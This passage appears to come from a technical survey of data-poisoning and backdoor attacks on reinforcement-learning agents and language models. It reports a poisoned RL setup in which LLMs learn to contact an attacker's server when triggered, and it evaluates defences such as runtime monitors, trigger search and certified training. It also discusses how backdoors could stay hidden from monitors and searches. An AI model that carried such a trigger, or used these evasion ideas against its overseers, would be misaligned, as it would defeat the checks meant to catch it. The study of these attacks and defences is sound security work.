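The attacker still needs a way to poison the earlier training and a server that the model can reach during reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that this combination is hard to obtain in practice. Their experiments also favoured the attacker, because the server had the correct answer to every training and test question. A real attacker might not know the questions, and would find it harder to give a very capable model better answers than its own.

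### Measuring success in text

In a control task, an evaluator can usually check whether the agent took the target action. A language model's server calls are equally easy to count, but most misleading rules for language models concern what an answer says. These are harder to check because many different wordings can follow the same rule.

Most control studies place the trigger in the environment the agent trained in, so held-out inputs are a harder test. The figure to compare with theirs is Claude Haiku 4.5's 98% on training questions, not its 13% on held-out ones. Lai and colleagues found that adding more varied training questions narrowed this gap.

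Accuracy on held-out questions can overstate how well a model reasons. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from about 10% to 30%, but it sent about 20% of the questions to a server that had the answers. If it would otherwise have got nine in ten of those wrong, using the server's answers would by itself have added about 18 percentage points.

#### False activations

Control studies usually measure stealth by the agent's return without the trigger. For a language model, the rate at which the planted behaviour appears without the trigger is more informative. In a version of the attack that used a trigger, Qwen3-8B contacted the server on about 30% of held-out questions with the trigger and never without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server on about 73% of questions with the trigger, but also on about 7% of those without it.

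Lai and colleagues argue that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't reliably expose the rule by random sampling. That is plausible for Qwen3-8B, but a random sample of 50 ordinary answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 would have a 97% chance of containing at least one server call, though the defender would have to recognise it.

#### Judgements by other models

When no simple rule can classify an answer, researchers often use another model to score it. Rando and Tramèr scored answers to 224 held-out prompts with a reward model trained on clean data. They removed the trigger before scoring so that it couldn't affect the results. On ordinary comparisons, such a model matched the human labels only about 73% of the time, so its score for a single answer is weak evidence, though its average score can reveal a large change in behaviour.

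A judge can also measure the wrong thing. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content, on 409 training answers. It flagged 13, none of which contained a server call. In a similar check, Claude Haiku flagged 22 answers, one of which was a real case. Its precision was therefore 4.5%, but precision doesn't account for the calls the judge missed. For the insecure code, Lai and colleagues instead searched for one pattern, which makes the count easy to repeat but misses any other flaw the model may have learned.

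#### Distance from a clean model

Studies of preference data often measure how far the poisoned policy has moved. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) compares the probabilities that a poisoned policy and a cleanly trained one give to 100 candidate answers. Reversing the 30% of labels with the most influence on training left ordinary DPO at a distance of 0.155, where 0 means no change. That attack had no target policy. Like lost return in a control task, the distance measures damage but doesn't show that the model learned a rule the attacker chose.

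## Can a misled agent be recognised and repaired?

A defender checking a finished agent usually knows neither the target policy nor the trigger, so they can't calculate a mismatch rate or an attack success rate. Both compare the agent's actions with the ones the attacker wanted. The defender has to look for indirect signs: unusual actions, an unexplained loss of return, disagreement with a planner or a trusted policy, or a decision that flips when a small part of the input changes.

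The table applies these signs to three agents in the chain of five states. An attack taught the first agent to choose "left" at the wall. The second also stays at the wall, but correctly, because its designer put a charging point there and the true rewards favour staying. The third has a backdoor that makes it go left when the lamp is on, but the defender tests it with the lamp off.

| Sign | Misled at the wall | Correctly stays at the wall | Backdoor, lamp off |
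|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left where most agents go right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earns less than expected | Yes, if it starts at the wall | No | No |
| Disagrees with a planner that uses the true rewards | Yes, at the wall | No | No |
| Changes its action when one detail of the input changes | No | No | Only if the defender tries the lamp |

We can't tell the first agent from the second by unusual actions alone. A planner can tell them apart, but it needs the true rewards and has to search far enough ahead. The goal is four moves from the wall, so a planner that searches only three moves ahead calculates the same total reward for every route and can't rule out "left".

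### Watching for unusual actions

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, describe a defence that monitors an agent while it runs and replaces suspicious actions. The defender first records clean runs and calculates the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability given to each action $k$. At every later step, the agent's current probabilities $p_{t,k}$ produce a drift score:

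$$D_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2.$$

Suppose an agent with two actions gives "left" an average probability of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A step where it gives "left" a probability of 0.10 scores 1, and a step where that probability is 0.95 scores 324. The formula ignores the state, so an agent that correctly takes a rare action scores as high as one responding to a trigger.

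The method judges a whole run by combining its average drift with the share of its steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. It flags the run if the combined score exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so it also flags about one clean run in twenty.

The method intervenes only when the last five steps have all been suspicious. It then has a 50% chance of replacing the agent's action with the action that was most common at the same point in clean runs. It repeats this check at every step, so one step that isn't suspicious stops the replacements until five in a row are suspicious again. Waiting for five steps reduces false alarms, but a backdoor that needs only one wrong action to cause harm will have done so before the method intervenes.

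The table lists average scores in four Atari games and win rates in three contests between simulated robots. The last row shows the win rate of a cooperating team.

| Task | Trigger | Normal | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Patch on screen | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | Patch on screen | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | Patch on screen | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
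| Pong | Patch on screen | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Opponent's moves | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | Opponent's moves | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal | Opponent's moves | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Team trained with QMIX | Texture | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |

The defence restored nearly all the lost performance, and in Breakout the agent scored more than it normally does. This is puzzling because the replacement actions depend on elapsed time, not on the ball's position. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to "regularization effects", but that doesn't explain how the agent hits the ball.

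They also tested a patch that moves around the corners of the screen over four steps, triggers that combine several team members' actions, and the attack that keeps false rewards within the normal range. Against the last attack, BehaviorGuard recovered all the lost performance, while SHINE, an earlier defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent, recovered 72%. SHINE did slightly better against ordinary triggers.

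#### False alarms and costs

In the robot contests, BehaviorGuard detected 88 to 92% of triggered episodes at a false alarm rate of 1%. Half the test episodes contained a trigger. If only one episode in a thousand contained one, about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

Backdoors spread the drift scores out in the single-agent games but bunched them together in these contests, so for the contests Yu and colleagues also measured how abruptly the pattern of scores changes. Without this measure, the detection rate at the same false alarm rate fell to between 45 and 52%. A defender who doesn't know the attack may not know whether to look for scores that spread out or bunch together.

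Calibrating BehaviorGuard and playing 1,000 episodes with it took 35 minutes. Playing them without a defence took 14 minutes, and SHINE took almost seven hours. But SHINE changes the agent itself, while BehaviorGuard leaves the wrong rule in the network and has to keep running for as long as anyone uses the agent.

Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor inevitably shifts an agent's action probabilities, even when the trigger is absent. A table of Q-values is a counterexample, because a backdoor can change its entries for "lamp on" without changing those for "lamp off". For neural networks, the evidence for the shift is limited to the attacks they tested, and they leave attackers who deliberately minimise it to future work. They acknowledge that new opponents or an updated policy may require new clean runs. A customer who downloaded a poisoned agent may not have a clean one to record.

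*PolicyGuard* (2026) also judges each step as it happens, without access to the agent's parameters. It uses the uncertainty of a model fitted to episodes from the normal environment. This uncertainty rises when the agent's behaviour departs from those episodes, so a correct response to a new situation could raise it too.

### Searching for the trigger

A defender with a simulator can look for a trigger before anyone else uses it. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, treat this as a planning problem in which the planner plays the attacker and tries to make the agent fail:

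1. **Search.** The planner tries sequences of moves by an opponent and scores each by how much reward the agent loses. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its simulations on promising branches. New moves come either from the whole range or from the region around the best move so far.
2. **Check.** The defender replays the most harmful sequences and keeps those that cause a recognisable failure, such as a simulated humanoid falling over.
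3. **Repair.** When an opponent later makes a move close to one in a confirmed trigger, the planner simulates alternatives to the agent's chosen action and carries out the best one.

The method doesn't need clean data or the agent's parameters. Chen and colleagues tested it on opponents' moves in two robot contests and on signal patterns sent by a user of a simulated mobile network. PolicyCleanse, an earlier defence, trains a separate agent to look for triggers. The table shows how often each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes.

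| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Ant robot | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Network, trigger nearly always works | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

Planning made the most difference for the humanoid and for the less responsive network backdoors. In the ant task, random search did as well as PolicyCleanse, so triggers there were easy to find.

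The search reported no triggers in clean agents. This matters because the search looks for anything that makes an agent fail, and a clean agent can have weaknesses that nobody planted. Chen and colleagues also compared the triggers they found with the planted ones, which a real defender couldn't do. For the humanoid, the average distance between them was 8.9, compared with 12.7 between the planted trigger and ordinary behaviour, so the search had found something similar to the planted trigger but not the trigger itself.

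#### Patches on a screen

For Atari games, the method divides the screen into 49 squares, covers each in turn and records whether the agent's action changes. If exactly one square makes a difference, the frame counts as a vote for that square; the method ignores other frames. The square with the most votes is the suspected trigger.

The evidence can come from very few frames. With a square patch, only 15 of 1,000 frames counted, and 14 of them pointed to the right place. When a clean agent saw the same kind of patch, 18 frames counted, and 9 of them pointed to a single square. An important game object, such as the ball, could also receive votes, because covering it can change a sensible agent's action.

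In Pong, where the highest possible score was 1, the defence raised the agent's score when the trigger was present from 0.03 to 0.95. With a larger patch, the defended agent scored 0.75.

#### Repair by replanning

Under attack, the humanoid won 34.7% of its contests without a defence and 53.3% with replanning. A clean agent won 47%. The defended agent won more often than the clean one, so part of its gain must come from the planner helping with the task rather than from removing the backdoor's effect. In the ant task, PolicyCleanse, which retrains the agent, did better than replanning, winning 40.3% of contests compared with 31.3%.

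Correcting each action took about 2,000 simulated steps for the robots and 50 for the mobile network. Those 50 steps took 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for the control system.

The method also depends on a trustworthy simulator. In the malicious simulator of Rathbun and colleagues, an agent that obeys the trigger continues normally, so a search for harm would find none and a planner would recommend obeying. Chen and colleagues used existing attack designs, none of them built to evade this search, and acknowledge that the search may miss rare triggers.

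### Preparing for the worst true reward

Defenders who control training can try to limit the effect of poisoning without detecting it, for example by widening action gaps. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) instead exploits a pattern left by attackers who change the rewards as little as possible. The attacker in the paper makes the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that lets the target policy beat every rival by a margin $\varepsilon$. Rivals that the attacker had to push down therefore end up exactly $\varepsilon$ behind, so the defender can identify them by this tie.

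The defender knows the false rewards $\hat R$ and can work out the target policy, because it is the best policy under them. Let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^\dagger_{s,a}$ be the target policy with its action in $s$ changed to $a$. The true rewards must then have the form

$$R=\hat R+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\big(\psi^{\pi^\dagger_{s,a}}-\psi^{\pi^\dagger}\big),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0,$$

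where $\Theta$ contains the changes that leave a policy exactly $\varepsilon$ behind. The defender doesn't know the numbers $\alpha_{s,a}$, so the agent chooses the policy whose worst score over all of them is highest. A linear program finds it. The policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least as high as its score under the false rewards.

In the chain, episodes start equally often in each of the four states, and the margin is close to zero. The only suspicious tie is between "left" and "right" at the wall. The true reward for bumping must be lower than it appears, and the true rewards for moves towards the goal must be higher, but the agent cannot determine by how much. Its best protection is to go left at the wall 44% of the time and right 56% of the time. This gives an average return of 0.609 under both the false and the true rewards. Under the true rewards, the misled agent's return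 is 0.287 and the unattacked agent's is 0.634.

In a different four-state chain, Banihashem and colleagues found a true score of −0.42 for the target policy, 0.03 for the defended policy and 0.34 for the best one. The guarantee doesn't cover improvement in every case, because in some environments the defended agent does worse than the misled one under some possible true rewards.

#### What the protection costs

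A defender who doesn't know the attacker's margin has to guess an upper limit for it. If the guess is too low, the defence has no effect and the agent learns the target policy. If it is too high, the defence may mistake honest rewards for poisoned ones. In a chain that nobody has attacked, always going right scores about 0.035 higher than the next-best policy, with returns multiplied by $1-\gamma$. With any limit above 0.035, the defence would treat this gap as a sign of an attack. The agent would then go left at the wall 44% of the time, and its return would fall from 0.634 to 0.609.

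Noise in the rewards hides the ties. Banihashem and colleagues found that accepting approximate ties helped with noisy rewards but could lower performance without noise. Their method also requires a complete reward table, and they left larger problems to future work.

They did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence, but their theorems show that such an attacker could defeat it by choosing a margin above the defender's limit. Even then, the defence forces the attacker to make larger changes to the rewards.

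### Limiting what altered data can do

A certificate is a proof that an attack below a certain size can't change a result. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) provide certificates for agents that learn from a fixed record of trajectories, each covering one episode. They divide the trajectories into separate groups, train one network on each group and let the networks vote on every action. Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote per action. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes.

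If 35 of 50 networks vote to brake and 15 vote to accelerate, an attacker who changes nine votes still leaves a majority of 26 to 24 for braking. In general, changing $K$ votes can't alter the outcome if the winning action leads by more than $2K$ votes. This holds even if the attacker knows about the defence, and even in states with a trigger that the defender has never seen. But it guarantees only that the agent chooses the action it would have chosen without the poisoning, which may still be a bad one.

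With 50 networks, the agent's actions could withstand an average of about 17 changed trajectories in the game Freeway and about 2 in Breakout. Even the safest actions withstood changes to only 0.02% of the trajectories in Freeway and 0.01% in Breakout. The number of networks limits this protection, because even a unanimous vote of 50 is safe against only about 24 changes, however large the dataset is. More networks would raise the limit but leave each with less data. The certificate counts a trajectory as changed even if the attacker altered only one step in it.

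Voting reduced the score in Freeway only slightly, from 12.0 to 11.0. In Breakout the score fell from 98 to 60, but the normally trained agent's scores varied so much that the size of the loss is uncertain. Pooling votes over several steps strengthened the certificates in Freeway, where the right action seldom changes. In Breakout, pooling over four steps reduced the score to 15. A version that adjusts the number of pooled steps took 108 seconds to run an episode of Breakout, instead of 2.

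Wu and colleagues also certify a minimum total reward by following every sequence of events that the changed votes could produce. The method works only where the same action always has the same result, and the number of possibilities grows so quickly that they limited the Breakout test to 75 steps.

#### Certificates for the whole policy

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend certificates to continuous actions and to environments with chance outcomes. They use differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training so that no small part of the data has much influence. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, the expected return after poisoning satisfies

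$$J(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ e^{-\eta}\big(J(\pi)-b\delta\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return without poisoning. The numbers $\eta$ and $\delta$ limit how much the altered data can affect training. With $\delta$ close to zero, $\eta=0.69$ guarantees half the normal return.

Liu and colleagues could guarantee that performance would fall by no more than half with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The drawback is that their method adds noise to training even when nobody has poisoned the data. Because an agent can learn a misleading rule without losing any return, they also certify its actions in individual states, though these guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty.

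### What does a failed search show?

If 1,000 test episodes pass without a failure, the failure rate in episodes of that kind is probably below 0.3%. But a misleading rule may apply only in states those episodes never reach, such as the wall of the chain when every episode starts in state 2. The attacker decides when a backdoor's trigger appears, so a trigger that is rare in ordinary use can still be dangerous. The language models in the previous section, which rarely call the server, are a milder case because enough ordinary tests would reveal the calls.

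A guided search is more informative, but it requires a signal to follow. Suppose a trigger is one exact sequence of left and right moves, and the agent behaves normally until the sequence is complete. Partial sequences then provide no signal to guide the planner. With 1,000 random attempts, a defender has a 62% chance of finding a 10-move sequence but only a 0.1% chance of finding a 20-move one.

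A failed search should reassure the defender more if the same search usually finds triggers that are present. Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor, and the search never raises a false alarm. At Chen and colleagues' detection rate for the humanoid, one failed search reduces that chance to 0.03%. At their rate for the least responsive network backdoors, it falls to 2.9%, and at PolicyCleanse's rate for the same backdoors, it falls only to 8.9%. These figures apply only if the unknown trigger resembles the ones the researchers planted, and an attacker who knows about the search would try to avoid that resemblance.
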